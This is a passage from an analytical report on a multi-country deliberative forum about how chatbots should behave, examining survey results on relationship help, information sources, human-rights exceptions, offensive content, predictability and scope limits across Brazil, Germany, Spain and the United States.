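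### Help with relationships between people

A chatbot can also help people with their human relationships. Chang and colleagues discuss this under the heading of romance, but the proposals refer to "relationships with other humans" in general, so they cover making up with a brother as well as flirting on a dating app.

Participants rated this kind of help with and without the condition that the other person knows about it. They then placed themselves on a scale between the two positions. The table gives the shares in favour and, in the last row, the share who came down on the side of openness:

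| Help from a chatbot | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the other person knowing | 35.3 → 29.0 | 21.4 → 18.3 | 16.0 → 18.7 | 26.3 → 25.9 |
| Only if the other person knows | 56.3 → 57.3 | 64.7 → 61.6 | 53.1 → 54.4 | 51.1 → 52.1 |
| Scale: only if the other person knows | 58.4 → 64.5 | 72.4 → 69.9 | 67.0 → 71.1 | 62.5 → 63.1 |

Majorities in all four countries opposed secret help, from 52.3 per cent in Brazil to 67.2 per cent in Spain. The forum had its clearest effect in Brazil, where participants' average rating fell by 0.45 points while the control group's rose by 0.28 (a difference in differences of −0.729). Participants started below the control group and ended further below it, so regression to the mean doesn't explain the change.

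Openness scored higher on the scale than as a separate proposal, by 7 points in Brazil and 17 in Spain, probably because some people dislike the idea of a chatbot helping with relationships. They can reject the proposal despite its condition, but both ends of the scale allow the help, so they choose the end that requires honesty. In Spain, 23.4 per cent opposed even the open version. The scale is therefore good evidence that people prefer open help to secret help, but the separate proposal better indicates how many want chatbots to help at all.

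This condition is harder for a company to meet than notifying its own users. A messaging app could label messages written by its built-in chatbot. But if a woman asks a chatbot how to apologise to her sister and then types the apology herself, only she can tell her sister that a chatbot helped. The proposals also treat very different kinds of help alike. Many people who would want to know that a chatbot had written a love letter would presumably not expect to hear about every piece of advice, but participants had no way to make that distinction.

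### Companion use and its effects

YouGov recruited only adults for the forum, so its results don't cover teenagers, who also use chatbots for company. A Gallup study published in November 2026 surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. Gault (2026) reports in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* that 33 per cent had used AI as a companion and 68 per cent had asked it for advice. In most countries, young people were more likely to rate the quality of their AI companionship as medium than as high or low.

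Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’* (2026) found that 27 per cent of American adults who use the internet have significant social or emotional interactions with chatbots. A third of that group, or about 9 per cent of adult internet users, think of their chatbot as a friend.

Romance seems to be a small part of this, even on a platform known for companionship. When Zhang and colleagues asked Character.AI users to describe their relationship with chatbots in their own words, 3.6 per cent of those still using them after a year described a romantic or intimate partner, and 42.3 per cent a supportive companion.

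The evidence on loneliness is mixed. In the Gallup study, young people who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness, but the researchers warned that lonely people may be more likely to turn to AI. About 93 per cent of everyone surveyed had at least one strong in-person friendship, so AI companions hadn't replaced friends for most of them.

Zhang and colleagues found that people who kept using chatbots socially had lower well-being, mainly because they spent less time with other people in person. The association was weak, and the study can't establish which came first because it measured chatbot use, time with others and well-being all in the second survey. People who were seeing less of their friends for some other reason may have turned to a chatbot.

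A randomised experiment gives better evidence about cause. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 625 active ChatGPT users give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. Compared with the one-day group, the two-week group became slightly less lonely, met more people in person and spent more time socialising. The difference in loneliness was still there two weeks after people went back to using AI.

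Productivity, not company, was the most frequent use of ChatGPT for 84.4 per cent of these people, and some reported that without AI they had asked other people for help. If a chatbot makes people lonelier partly because they ask it for help instead of a colleague or a friend, limiting it to friendly companionship won't prevent that.

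## Which sources and viewpoints should inform a chatbot's advice

The forum had three proposals on a chatbot's sources of information and seven separate ones on viewpoints, which the survey called "perspectives". Suppose a father in Recife, Brazil, asks a chatbot whether schools should turn away unvaccinated children. A good answer needs facts, such as how well the vaccines work and what Brazilian law requires. It also needs to set out the trade-offs, because protecting one child's health may mean keeping another out of school. The chatbot could take the facts from the World Health Organization (WHO) and the trade-offs from a Brazilian parents' association.

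### Where the facts should come from

These are the shares in favour of each kind of source, in per cent, before and after the weekend:

| Source | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cite only peer-reviewed science or discussions in major press outlets | 61 → 68 | 81 → 84 | 67 → 71 | 57 → 65 |
| Draw primarily on globally recognised authorities, such as the WHO | 78 → 77 | 81 → 84 | 78 → 83 | 62 → 65 |
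| Draw primarily on the user's national organisations | 67 → 69 | 42 → 51 | 54 → 61 | 48 → 59 |

All three proposals ended with majority support in every country, though Germany's 51 per cent for national organisations is too close to 50 to be sure of a majority. Chang and colleagues write that national organisations got "slightly less support" than the other options. That description fits the United States, but in Germany the gap was 33 points.

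Support for national sources rose by about 11 points in the United States, 9 in Germany and 7 in Spain, and barely changed in Brazil. It is unclear how much of this the forum caused. The difference in differences (the participants' change minus the control group's) is positive in all four countries but significant only in Germany, where over half of it comes from a fall in the control group's average rating. In Spain, the control group's average rating rose half as much as the participants'.

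The one other significant effect on sources, a rise of 0.548 points in American support for peer-reviewed science or major press, is also doubtful. Regression to the mean could have produced it, since the American participants started 0.55 points below the control group and both groups finished at 6.76.

Some people supported two proposals that contradict each other if taken literally. At least 46 per cent of participants in Brazil, 44 per cent in Spain, 35 per cent in Germany and 24 per cent in the United States wanted chatbots to draw "primarily" on global authorities and also "primarily" on national organisations. They may have had different questions in mind, which call for different sources. For example, the WHO can tell the father in Recife how well a measles vaccine works, but he needs a Brazilian source to learn what the law requires of his son's school.

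The proposal on peer-reviewed science has a different problem. It groups scientific journals with newspapers, so anyone who trusted journals but not newspapers had no good answer.

The Behavioral Insights Team found widespread agreement in the conversations that chatbots should cite their sources. The survey asked only which sources to cite, so it did not measure how many participants held this view. Many participants had reason to want citations, which would let users check a chatbot's answers. After the weekend, the share who agreed that chatbots may misinterpret questions or give incorrect answers ranged from 50.3 per cent in Brazil to 77.5 per cent in Germany. A rule about sources would only partly address these errors, because a chatbot can misreport a good source.

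### Whose viewpoints should count

Most of the viewpoint proposals offered a choice between international, national and local organisations. The national and local versions each came in two forms. One applied "regardless of their human rights records or treatment of marginalized groups". The other made an exception for viewpoints that are inconsistent with fundamental human rights or marginalise some groups. These are the shares in favour, again in per cent:

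| Viewpoints to draw on | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International organisations, even if they conflict with local or national views | 70.0 → 62.4 | 64.5 → 62.7 | 47.1 → 55.1 | 52.0 → 54.8 |
| National organisations, regardless of human rights | 53.5 → 43.7 | 28.3 → 30.0 | 34.5 → 34.4 | 35.3 → 38.7 |
| National organisations, with the human-rights exception | 53.4 → 61.3 | 57.5 → 70.4 | 59.5 → 68.1 | 51.4 → 62.4 |
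| Local organisations, regardless of human rights | 45.8 → 45.9 | 24.9 → 27.1 | 33.1 → 29.2 | 32.5 → 40.5 |
| Local organisations, with the human-rights exception | 58.3 → 56.7 | 57.1 → 68.0 | 54.5 → 64.2 | 50.2 → 63.3 |
| The country in which "they were created" | 72.4 → 77.4 | 41.4 → 51.4 | 38.7 → 47.9 | 44.6 → 57.7 |
| Local media and national guidance, even against the chatbot maker's values | 66.6 → 62.3 | 67.5 → 71.2 | 68.8 → 75.2 | 58.3 → 64.0 |

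To see how these rules could lead to different answers, take the father's question again and imagine that he is using an American company's chatbot. The organisations below are invented:

| Rule | What the father might read |
|---|---|
| International organisations | A children's agency argues that no child should lose schooling over a parent's decision. |
| National organisations, regardless of human rights | A parents' association wants schools to turn unvaccinated children away, and wants clinics to serve migrant families last. |
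| National organisations, with the exception | The association's case for turning children away stays in, but its view on migrants is gone. |
| Local organisations | A Recife clinic suggests vaccinating at the school gate, because many parents can't take a morning off work. |
| Country of creation, if that means the chatbot's | American groups argue over religious exemptions. |

### The effect of the human-rights condition

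After the discussions, 30.0 per cent of German participants supported chatbots drawing on national organisations regardless of human rights, while 70.4 per cent supported it with an exception for human rights. The gap between the two versions was 34 points in Spain, 24 in the United States and 18 in Brazil. For local organisations, the gap was 41 points in Germany, 35 in Spain, 23 in the United States and 11 in Brazil.

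Whether the organisations were national or local mattered far less, changing support by about 5 points at most. The figures support Chang and colleagues' conclusion that participants cared more about human rights than about the level an organisation works at. In Germany, Spain and the United States, the human rights exception also determined whether international or national viewpoints were more popular. International organisations were 16 to 33 points more popular than national ones without the exception, but 8 to 13 points less popular than national ones with it.

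Brazilian participants came to make this distinction over the weekend. Beforehand, the two versions of the national proposal had almost equal support, at 53.5 and 53.4 per cent. The gap between their average ratings grew from 0.06 to 0.99 points over the weekend. It also grew in the control group, from 0.21 to 0.55, so part of the change might have happened anyway.

In the other three countries, the forum may have made the versions with the exception somewhat more popular. All six difference-in-differences estimates are positive (0.27 to 0.64 points), and two are statistically significant. The German result on local organisations is the more convincing of the two. Support among participants and the control group started within 0.06 points of each other, then rose by 0.39 among participants and fell by 0.25 in the control group.

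The wording probably explains part of the gap. Few people like to endorse anything "regardless of human rights records", and there was no neutral version that left human rights out. Without one, nobody can tell how much of Germany's 40-point gap arose because people liked the exception and how much because they disliked the other phrase.

The two versions also differ because "records" refers to organisations, whereas the exception applies to viewpoints. Under the exception, a chatbot could use sound vaccine advice from a health ministry with a bad human rights record. Chang and colleagues write that what mattered was whether the organisations respected human rights, which would be a stricter test than the one most participants supported.

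In practice, the company that makes the chatbot would also have to apply the exception, which is in tension with the last proposal in the table. In Spain, 75.2 per cent wanted chatbots to cite local media and national guidance even when these conflict with the maker's values, while only 34.4 per cent would use national organisations regardless of human rights. At least two fifths of Spaniards therefore supported the first and not the second. They seem to want human rights, but not the company's values, to overrule national organisations, yet the company would have to judge whether a conflict involved human rights or only its own values.

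Support for citing local media may be a little inflated, because the full proposal opened with an argument in its favour, "To ensure information is culturally relevant". The proposal concerns what a chatbot cites, so it belongs as much with the proposals on sources as with those on viewpoints. Hewitt and colleagues, who reused the forum's American data, list four proposals on sources and six on viewpoints, presumably because they put this one with the sources.

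### "The country in which they were created"

In Brazil, 77.4 per cent of participants backed the proposal that chatbots should set out the trade-offs on a topic "from the country in which they were created". No other proposal about viewpoints had as much support in any of the four countries. It is unclear what participants were agreeing to, because "they" could mean the chatbots or the trade-offs.

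If "they" in the proposal means the chatbots, which is the more natural reading, over three quarters of Brazilians wanted answers to questions like the father's to draw on the chatbot's home country. For ChatGPT or Meta's own chatbot, that is the United States. At least 39.7 per cent of Brazilians would then have backed two conflicting rules, this one and citing the user's local media even when that goes against the maker's values. If "they" means the trade-offs, the proposal refers to the country where the issue arises, usually the user's own, and the two rules are compatible.

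The results from the other countries fit the second reading fairly well. In Germany, Spain and the United States, support for this proposal fell between support for national organisations with the exception and without it, which is probably where support would fall for a neutral question about the user's own country. But in Brazil the proposal was more popular than either version, so a different reading of "they" can't be the whole explanation. The American figure can't help decide between the two readings, because they mean the same thing for an American using an American chatbot.

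Brazilian participants don't seem to have changed their understanding of the proposal during the weekend. Their average rating went from 7.70 to 7.73, while that of the control group, which received no briefing, went from 7.22 to 7.34. The forum's transcripts might show what people thought they were rating, but Goyal and colleagues could not cleanly match them to the survey questions. The Portuguese questionnaire would be quicker to check, because the word for "created" has a masculine or feminine ending that may show which noun it refers to. Until someone settles this, the 77.4 per cent is poor evidence that Brazilians want chatbots to reflect the outlook of the country that made them.

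The proposal fell short of a majority in Spain, at 47.9 per cent, so Chang and colleagues' published commentary is incorrect in saying that the "only two proposals" not approved by a majority across all countries were those that disregarded human rights. Those two failed in every country. In Germany, 51.4 per cent supported this proposal, but given the margin of error, that may not have been a majority.

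### Universal standards and local ones

In the Behavioral Insights Team's sample of the conversations, people tried to combine options that were separate in the survey. Some wanted chatbots to put international sources first on universal or widely accepted matters, such as respect for human rights, and to add local perspectives for nuance. A participant from Spain wanted "mainly information from international organizations, but adapted to the local level". That person could reasonably have supported both the international proposal and the local one with the exception, so the overlaps in the survey don't necessarily indicate confusion.

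Participants in many of the country groups treated human rights as a baseline, but they struggled to decide what counts as "widely accepted" and acknowledged that this makes universal standards hard to impose. The exception clearly rules out serving migrant families last, but the vaccination example raises the same difficulty, because it is less clear whether the exception rules out turning unvaccinated children away. One person may see turning them away as protecting a classmate with a weak immune system, while another may see it as denying a child an education. Majorities in all four countries supported the exception without having to agree on cases like this.

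The Behavioral Insights Team calls Brazil an outlier because its participants stressed that local perspectives were critical. The survey supports this only in part. Brazilians did give the most support to national organisations as a source of information, and their average rating for international viewpoints fell by 0.72 points, compared with 0.17 in the control group. This effect (−0.548) is significant, but Spain had a significant effect in the opposite direction (+0.491).

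But Brazilians rated international viewpoints higher than participants in the other three countries did, at 6.77 on average. Their support for local organisations with the human-rights exception and for citing local media was the lowest of the four countries. The exception also made less difference to them, which stands out more in the survey. The speakers may also have used "local" for anything Brazilian, whereas the survey separated local from national organisations.

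The weighting magnifies the answers of the 26 Brazilians with no more than primary education, which also raises the figures on local organisations. Chang and colleagues report that this group was more favourable to local viewpoints than other Brazilians were.

### Advice the forum did not ask about

According to Broxmeyer, the forum covered how chatbots should "provide guidance and advice". The proposals dealt with where that advice should come from, but not with whether a chatbot should give medical, legal or financial advice at all, or when it should send the user to a doctor or a lawyer. A participant who wanted health information to come from the WHO might still have thought that a chatbot should not suggest a dose.

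A forum in November 2025 came closer to this question. Meta and five other companies brought together 503 people in the United States and India to discuss AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. Participants were cautious about using agents for complex, high-risk medical or financial tasks, according to Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*. They were more open to it with privacy safeguards and user controls, such as the right to approve an action before it goes through. This result doesn't settle what people think about advice, because letting an agent move money is a bigger step than asking a chatbot about a pension.

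### Cultural tailoring in the later forums

Meta's October 2024 forum returned to the choice between local and universal answers. Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI* reports that participants supported AI agents tailored to their culture or region more than standardised ones. This doesn't show that opinion had moved towards local answers, because the question was different and none of the five countries took part in 2023. The choice between tailored and standardised agents also doesn't settle what an agent should do when a local norm conflicts with human rights, the issue that made the largest difference in 2023.

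The 2025 participants in India and the United States also favoured cultural tailoring. They preferred users telling the agent about their culture directly to the agent inferring it from their location or language. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* describes this as a preference for asking users about norms over making assumptions.

The 2023 proposals refer to "the user's national organizations", which assumes that a chatbot knows which nation is the user's. If a woman in Berlin writes to a chatbot in Turkish, it could infer German organisations from her location or Turkish ones from her language. She may want German sources for a question about school enrolment and Turkish viewpoints on a family quarrel, so the chatbot would have to ask her.

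## Predictability, offensive content and staying on topic

A chatbot can draw on excellent sources and still give erratic answers, insult people or answer questions it was never meant for. Nine of the forum's proposals dealt with these problems, which call for three separate limits:

- Predictability is about how much a chatbot's answers vary or surprise.
- Offence is about whether its answers may upset people, either through the subject or through the way it handles the subject.
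- Scope is about which questions it answers at all. A bank's chatbot that helps with lost cards might refuse to write a poem.

A chatbot's answers can be predictable but offensive, such as the same sexist joke every evening, or unpredictable but harmless, such as a new bedtime story each time. The survey tended to combine predictability and offensiveness, for example by contrasting "unpredictable and edgy" answers with "predictable and inoffensive" ones. Hewitt and colleagues list all seven proposals on the two subjects as a single topic.

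These are the percentages in favour before and after the weekend. An asterisk means that participants' average rating changed significantly more or less than the control group's.

| Limit | Proposal | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictability | Information chatbots should be predictable, not edgy | 70.9 → 75.8 | 63.2 → 75.0* | 69.9 → 74.8 | 71.2 → 75.8 |
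| Predictability | Entertainment chatbots should be unpredictable and edgy | 52.0 → 49.3 | 42.3 → 47.7 | 48.8 → 55.8* | 44.1 → 49.3 |
| Predictability | Users should control how predictable a chatbot is | 67.6 → 69.4 | 59.1 → 70.4 | 66.2 → 71.9 | 66.5 → 75.2 |
| Both | Chatbots should be predictable and inoffensive by default | 66.0 → 73.3 | 60.9 → 65.5 | 68.4 → 66.0 | 62.8 → 67.1 |
| Offence | Entertaining characters may give offensive responses | 52.4 → 45.7 | 37.5 → 44.8 | 42.5 → 49.2 | 45.1 → 52.7 |
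| Offence | Assistants may give offensive responses | 45.0 → 37.3 | 33.0 → 33.3 | 38.4 → 40.7 | 42.3 → 38.3 |
| Offence | All chatbots may, if users are informed | 56.0 → 49.7* | 41.1 → 41.9 | 47.9 → 50.8 | 44.5 → 50.7 |
| Scope | Entertaining characters should not answer other questions | 41.6 → 47.9 | 40.8 → 48.5 | 41.3 → 56.2* | 42.7 → 58.3 |
| Scope | Task-based chatbots should not answer other questions | 49.9 → 51.9 | 52.5 → 59.0 | 52.1 → 62.4* | 60.8 → 67.5 |

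### Predictable information, surprising entertainment

By the end of the forum, about 75 per cent of participants in each country wanted an information chatbot to give predictable answers. The four shares were within one percentage point of each other, the closest agreement on any of the forum's proposals, though opinion on romance with notice was nearly as close. Some of this closeness is luck, because samples of this size would usually differ by several points even if opinion were the same in all four countries.

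The wording also made predictability an easy choice. The alternative was "unpredictable and edgy", which hardly anyone would want from a chatbot when looking up a train time. Any participant who wanted varied but not edgy answers had no proposal to support.

The forum had a measurable effect on support for this proposal only in Germany, where support rose by 11.8 points. The share of Germans without an opinion fell by almost as much, from 14.1 to 2.7 per cent, so the new supporters were probably mostly people who hadn't thought about it before. Participants' and the control group's ratings started within 0.14 points of each other, so regression to the mean is unlikely to explain the effect. But a fall in the control group's rating accounts for about two fifths of the +0.709 effect.

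Participants were much more divided on entertainment chatbots. Around half wanted them to be unpredictable and edgy, a quarter or slightly fewer were opposed, and the rest were in the middle or had no opinion. Spain was the only country with a majority in favour. The increase in support there is one of the more convincing effects of the discussions, because participants' rating rose by 0.56 and the control group's by only 0.07. In the United States, the control group's rating rose more than the participants' did, so there is no reason to attribute the increase there to the discussions.

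Many participants wanted different behaviour from different kinds of chatbot. At least 31 per cent of Spaniards, 25 per cent of Brazilians and Americans and 23 per cent of Germans supported both predictable information chatbots and edgy entertainment ones.

### Offensive content

Letting an assistant give offensive responses was the least popular of the nine proposals in every country, with at most 40.7 per cent support. Opposition was also below half everywhere, ranging from 38.0 per cent in Brazil to 45.0 per cent in Germany.

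Support was 8 to 14 points higher when the chatbot was an entertaining character. This gap was only 3 to 7 points before the weekend, so the discussions seem to have made people pay more attention to a chatbot's purpose. The control group's ratings support that interpretation only in Spain, where the gap between the two average ratings grew by 0.53 points among participants and shrank by 0.31 in the control group. In the United States, it grew in both groups, but more in the control group.

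Notice raised support less for offensive content than for using past conversations and for human-like design, where it added 33 to 50 points. The proposal to allow offensive content with notice, which covered all chatbots, was only 9 to 12 points more popular than the one about assistants. Its support reached 50.8 per cent in Spain and 50.7 per cent in the United States, too close to 50 to be sure of a majority in either country. Chang and colleagues call it the most popular of the three proposals to allow offensive content, but the one about entertaining characters was more popular in Germany and the United States.

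The comparison is rough, because no proposal covered all chatbots without notice. Still, notice could plausibly matter less for offensive content than for record-keeping. A user who knows that a chatbot keeps records can decide what to tell it, but a warning about offensive jokes doesn't make them less insulting or reach the people they are about.

Brazilian participants' average ratings of all three proposals to allow offensive content fell by 0.39 to 0.51 points over the weekend, while the control group's hardly changed. Only the effect on the version with notice is significant (−0.654). The two groups had started almost level on it, at 6.13 and 6.01, so this is probably a real effect of the forum. According to Chang and colleagues, Brazilians who had never used a chatbot withdrew their support, which left a large gap between them and users.

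All three proposals referred to responses "in ways, or on topics, that some people might find offensive". This wording covers a frank answer about abortion, a comedian's swearing and a racist claim, so it is hard to know which of these participants had in mind. Someone who wanted chatbots to discuss abortion but not to insult anyone had to give a single rating for both.

Jackson (2025), in *Meta AI Allowed ‘Romantic or Sensual’ Chats With Children*, reports that Meta's internal guidelines had allowed chatbots to claim that Black people are less intelligent than white people. Evelyn Douek, a legal scholar quoted in Reuters' *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids* (2025), pointed out that producing such material is different from letting users post it.

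### Men, women and offence

German men and women disagreed most about offensive content. Chang and colleagues report a gap of about 20 percentage points on all three proposals to allow it, with around 60 per cent of men and 35 per cent of women in favour. The gap barely narrowed over the weekend.

Like the Brazilian figures on human-like design, these seem to be average ratings multiplied by ten, because the national shares in favour before the weekend, between 33 and 41 per cent, are too low to be consistent with them. If so, German men rated these proposals about 6 out of 10 and women about 3.5, on opposite sides of the midpoint. With around 200 people of each sex, a gap of 2 points or more is very unlikely to be due to chance.

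In Spain, the widest gap between men and women after the discussions was also on offensive content, in the version with notice. The oldest participants in Brazil and the United States were less favourable to offensive chatbots than younger ones, but in Spain 18-to-24-year-olds largely agreed with people over 54 in rejecting them.

Chatbot users were more favourable than non-users in all four countries. The American sample probably overrepresented users, so the slim US majorities for offensive content may not exist among all American adults.

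### A default and a user setting

In all four countries, majorities wanted chatbots to be predictable and inoffensive by default, and majorities also wanted users to control how predictable a chatbot is. At least 36 per cent of Germans, 38 per cent of Spaniards, 42 per cent of Americans and 43 per cent of Brazilians supported both.

The default applies to everyone who never opens the settings, including a child who has borrowed a phone. People who want something else can change it. Meta has since written that the forum helped it choose a more neutral default.

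The default proposal covered both predictability and offensive content, but the proposal on user control mentioned only predictability. The results therefore show support for letting users ask for more surprising answers, but don't show whether participants would support letting users turn off the limit on offensive ones. The closest proposal, to allow offensive responses from all chatbots if users are informed, was 20 to 28 points less popular than user control. But informing users doesn't give them control, so participants might have rated a proposal to let users turn off the limit more highly.

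The forum had no statistically significant effect on support for either proposal. German support for user control rose by 11.3 points, but the control group's average rating rose slightly more than the participants' did. The evidence for an effect is stronger in the United States, where participants' average rating rose by 0.41 points while the control group's did not change. An effect of that size is about the smallest the forum could detect.

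### Keeping a chatbot to its purpose

The two proposals on scope would stop a chatbot from answering questions outside its purpose. After the weekend, this restriction had majority support in every country for task-based chatbots, though Brazil's 51.9 per cent is too close to 50 to be conclusive.

Support for restricting entertaining characters rose by 14.9 points in Spain and 15.6 in the United States, turning minorities into majorities. Only the Spanish rise survives comparison with the control group:

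| Restrict entertaining characters | Participants | Control group | Difference in differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | +0.904 | +0.441 | +0.464* |
| United States | +0.582 | +0.30 | +0.28 |

In both countries, the control group's average rose about half as much as the participants'. Many of the new American supporters probably had no opinion before. The share of Americans who answered "do not know" fell from 23.5 per cent in the first survey, the highest for any of these nine proposals, to 12.9 per cent in the second.

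The wording may have contributed to the uncertainty. Hewitt and colleagues reproduce the survey's version, which says that a chatbot with an entertaining personality "should not be able to respond to questions outside of that unrelated to entertainment". Participants had to work out what "that" referred to and remember that agreeing meant opposing such responses. Stanford's tables omit the last three words, which makes the restriction look stricter than it was. For example, a chatbot that plays a pirate could recommend a film under the survey's wording, but perhaps not under the shortened one.

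The Spanish effect on task-based chatbots is larger (+0.606), and less of it comes from change in the control group, whose rating rose by 0.20 while the participants' rose by 0.81. Participants started 0.33 points below the control group and ended 0.27 above it, so regression to the mean could explain some but not all of the change. This change and their growing support for edgy entertainment suggest that Spanish participants came to think a chatbot should do only the job it was built for.

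In Germany and the United States, support for restricting task-based chatbots was 9 to 11 points higher than support for restricting entertaining ones, which fits Chang and colleagues' claim that people clearly distinguished between the two. But in Brazil and Spain, the average ratings for the two restrictions were less than 0.2 points apart.

### A comedy chatbot asked for medical advice

Suppose a chatbot plays a grumpy stand-up comic. Between jokes, a user asks whether she can take ibuprofen with her blood-pressure tablets.

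A rule that keeps a chatbot on topic deals with this directly, because the chatbot doesn't answer questions outside its scope. Majorities in Spain and the United States supported the rule, and in Brazil and Germany supporters clearly outnumbered opponents. The rule also makes edgy entertainment easier to accept, since an unpredictable comedy chatbot can do less damage if it never gives medical advice.

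The proposals on predictability sort chatbots by purpose. Without that limit, the comic would count as entertainment and should give priority to surprising answers, even about drugs. But the danger comes from the question, whatever the chatbot was built for. A more sensible rule, which participants were not asked to rate, would treat the comic as an information chatbot while it answers a medical question.

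Limiting offensive content wouldn't protect a user who asks how much medicine to take. A chatbot could politely tell her to take as much as she likes, which could put her in hospital, and advice to ask a pharmacist would be good even if it were worded rudely. A predictability setting wouldn't be enough either, because a chatbot can give the same wrong answer every time.

The limit on scope could also stop a chatbot from helping in an emergency. If a man tells the comic that he has chest pain, a chatbot that is not "able to respond" can't tell him to call an ambulance. Many people who supported the restriction would presumably want the chatbot to break character and send him to a doctor, but the survey didn't offer that exception, so there is no way to count them.

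## Where the four countries agreed and differed

After the weekend, majorities in all four countries supported letting chatbots use online activity with permission, but the majority was 58.4 per cent in Germany and 83.2 per cent in Brazil. Whether that counts as agreement depends on the measure. Three are useful:

- Same side: more than half of participants support a proposal in every country, or in none.
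- Similar shares: only a small gap separates the countries with the highest and lowest support.
- Same direction: the forum moved opinion the same way in every country.

Chang and colleagues run no statistical tests between countries, but their tables contain enough data to apply all three measures. The tables give the share in favour for 36 questions, made up of 34 proposals and the two scales, one on human-like design and one on openness about a chatbot's help with relationships.

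### Majorities on the same side

| Number of questions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Majority in favour in all four countries | 16 | 21 |
| Majority in favour in none | 8 | 7 |
| Majority in favour in some | 12 | 8 |

By this measure the countries agreed on 28 of the 36 questions after the weekend, up from 24 before it. But on five of the 21 questions with majorities in all four countries, at least one country's majority was 55 per cent or less, so another sample might not have shown a majority there.

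The conditions attached to a proposal predict much of this pattern. Eleven proposals required notice, permission or respect for human rights, and all but two of them, on offensive content and romance, won majorities in all four countries. Six proposals explicitly omitted such safeguards, and five of those failed to win a majority in any country. The sixth, which would let users do anything legal with a chatbot whether or not they were informed, won a majority only in Brazil.

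In most of the eight split results, the differences between countries were fairly small. Support for edgy entertainment chatbots, for example, ranged from 47.7 to 55.8 per cent.

### How far apart the countries were

These are the questions with the widest and narrowest gaps after the weekend, in per cent in favour:

| Proposal | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
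| Use online activity, no condition mentioned | 65.0 | 32.1 | 58.5 | 43.4 | 32.9 |
| Trade-offs from the country in which "they were created" | 77.4 | 51.4 | 47.9 | 57.7 | 29.5 |
| Use online activity with permission | 83.2 | 58.4 | 79.6 | 70.6 | 24.8 |
| Any use within legal bounds, informed or not | 63.7 | 47.3 | 47.5 | 41.8 | 21.9 |
| Limit chatbots to friendly companionship | 78.2 | 77.8 | 76.6 | 72.8 | 5.4 |
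| Any use, including romance, if informed | 37.7 | 37.2 | 37.2 | 36.6 | 1.1 |
| Information chatbots should be predictable | 75.8 | 75.0 | 74.8 | 75.8 | 1.0 |

Brazil had the highest support on each of the four questions that divided the countries most. The typical gap between countries was much smaller, about 10 or 11 points.

Even if opinion were the same in all four countries, samples of this size would usually produce a gap of around 5 points on a question that divided people evenly, and a gap above 9 points about one time in 20. Weighting makes both figures somewhat larger. The 16 gaps under 10 points are therefore weak evidence of any national difference. The gap on online activity is far too large to be due to chance.

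The countries also moved a little closer together, with the average gap falling from 14.6 to 12.5 percentage points. The control group can be compared only on average ratings. On that measure, the average gap between the highest-rating and lowest-rating countries fell from 1.15 to 0.99 points among participants and rose from 0.89 to 0.94 in the control group. The discussions appear to have narrowed the gap, though participants in the four countries started further apart than the control groups did, so regression to the mean may account for some of the change.

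### Moving together and moving apart

The difference in differences can be compared across the four countries for 35 questions, and it has the same sign in all four on ten of them. If the signs were random, they would all match on about four questions, but this is only a rough benchmark because answers to related proposals tend to move together.

Of the ten proposals, eight have positive estimates. These are all three proposals on sources of information, along with deletable chat histories, permission to use online activity, standardised responses, predictable information chatbots and national viewpoints with the human-rights exception. The estimates are negative for using past conversations and for human-like design when users aren't told. Most of the individual estimates aren't statistically significant, but together they suggest that the forum moved participants in all four countries slightly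 towards safeguards and dependable information.

On two proposals the forum had significant effects in opposite directions. The table compares them with two on which countries really did move apart (asterisks mark significant effects):

| Proposal | Average ratings, before → after | Effects | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| International viewpoints | Brazil 7.49 → 6.77, Spain 5.97 → 6.28 | −0.548*, +0.491* | 1.52 → 0.49 |
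| Secret help with relationships | Brazil 4.44 → 3.99, Germany 3.16 → 3.04 | −0.729*, +0.451* | 1.28 → 0.95 |
| Past conversations, with notice | Spain 7.17 → 7.67, Germany 7.35 → 7.10 | +0.895*, −0.39 | 0.18 → 0.57 |
| Human-like design, with notice | Spain 5.38 → 6.27, United States 5.56 → 5.66 | +0.696*, −0.30 | 0.18 → 0.61 |

Support for international viewpoints fell in Brazil and rose in Spain, which brought the two countries closer together because Brazilian support had started much higher. The same happened with secret help. On that question, the effect in Germany is positive because support fell in the control group.

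In the last two rows, countries that started at almost the same level ended further apart. Their effects differed by 1.3 and 1.0 points. Both differences are statistically significant, as the threshold is roughly 0.65 points once the uncertainty in both countries' effects is combined. Majorities in every country still favoured both proposals at the end.

### General attitudes and national profiles

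Participants also said whether AI had a positive impact and whether they agreed with several statements about chatbots. The measure of impact combines three questions, on everyday life, work and personal life, according to a later report by the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab. It therefore measures what people think AI does for them, and someone could give a positive answer while worrying about its effect on society. These are the shares who agreed, in per cent, before and after:

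| View | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI has a positive impact | 77.6 → 81.7 | 56.4 → 61.0 | 65.8 → 74.6 | 49.8 → 54.4 |
| Chatbots replicate biases in their training data | 47.7 → 50.6 | 56.2 → 60.1 | 52.6 → 63.9 | 57.3 → 69.0 |
| Chatbots increase the spread of fake news | 40.8 → 32.4 | 57.1 → 58.0 | 44.3 → 43.3 | 49.9 → 50.0 |
| People will feel less lonely with chatbots | 48.4 → 48.5 | 31.3 → 38.9 | 43.6 → 54.2 | 39.9 → 45.6 |
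| Chatbots help people become more creative | 66.7 → 71.6 | 52.9 → 62.0 | 53.8 → 60.6 | 55.0 → 59.7 |
| Students will lose the ability to think critically | 59.9 → 52.8 | 60.8 → 58.9 | 69.2 → 64.8 | 63.0 → 62.3 |
| Automation by chatbots saves companies time and resources | 51.2 → 51.5 | 74.9 → 80.3 | 74.4 → 84.2 | 70.9 → 75.3 |

In all four countries, more participants came to see AI as positive, and more also came to see it as biased. These changes are compatible, since a weekend of briefings can teach people about both AI's uses and its faults. Chang and colleagues publish no control group figures for these questions, so the forum may not have caused all of the change.

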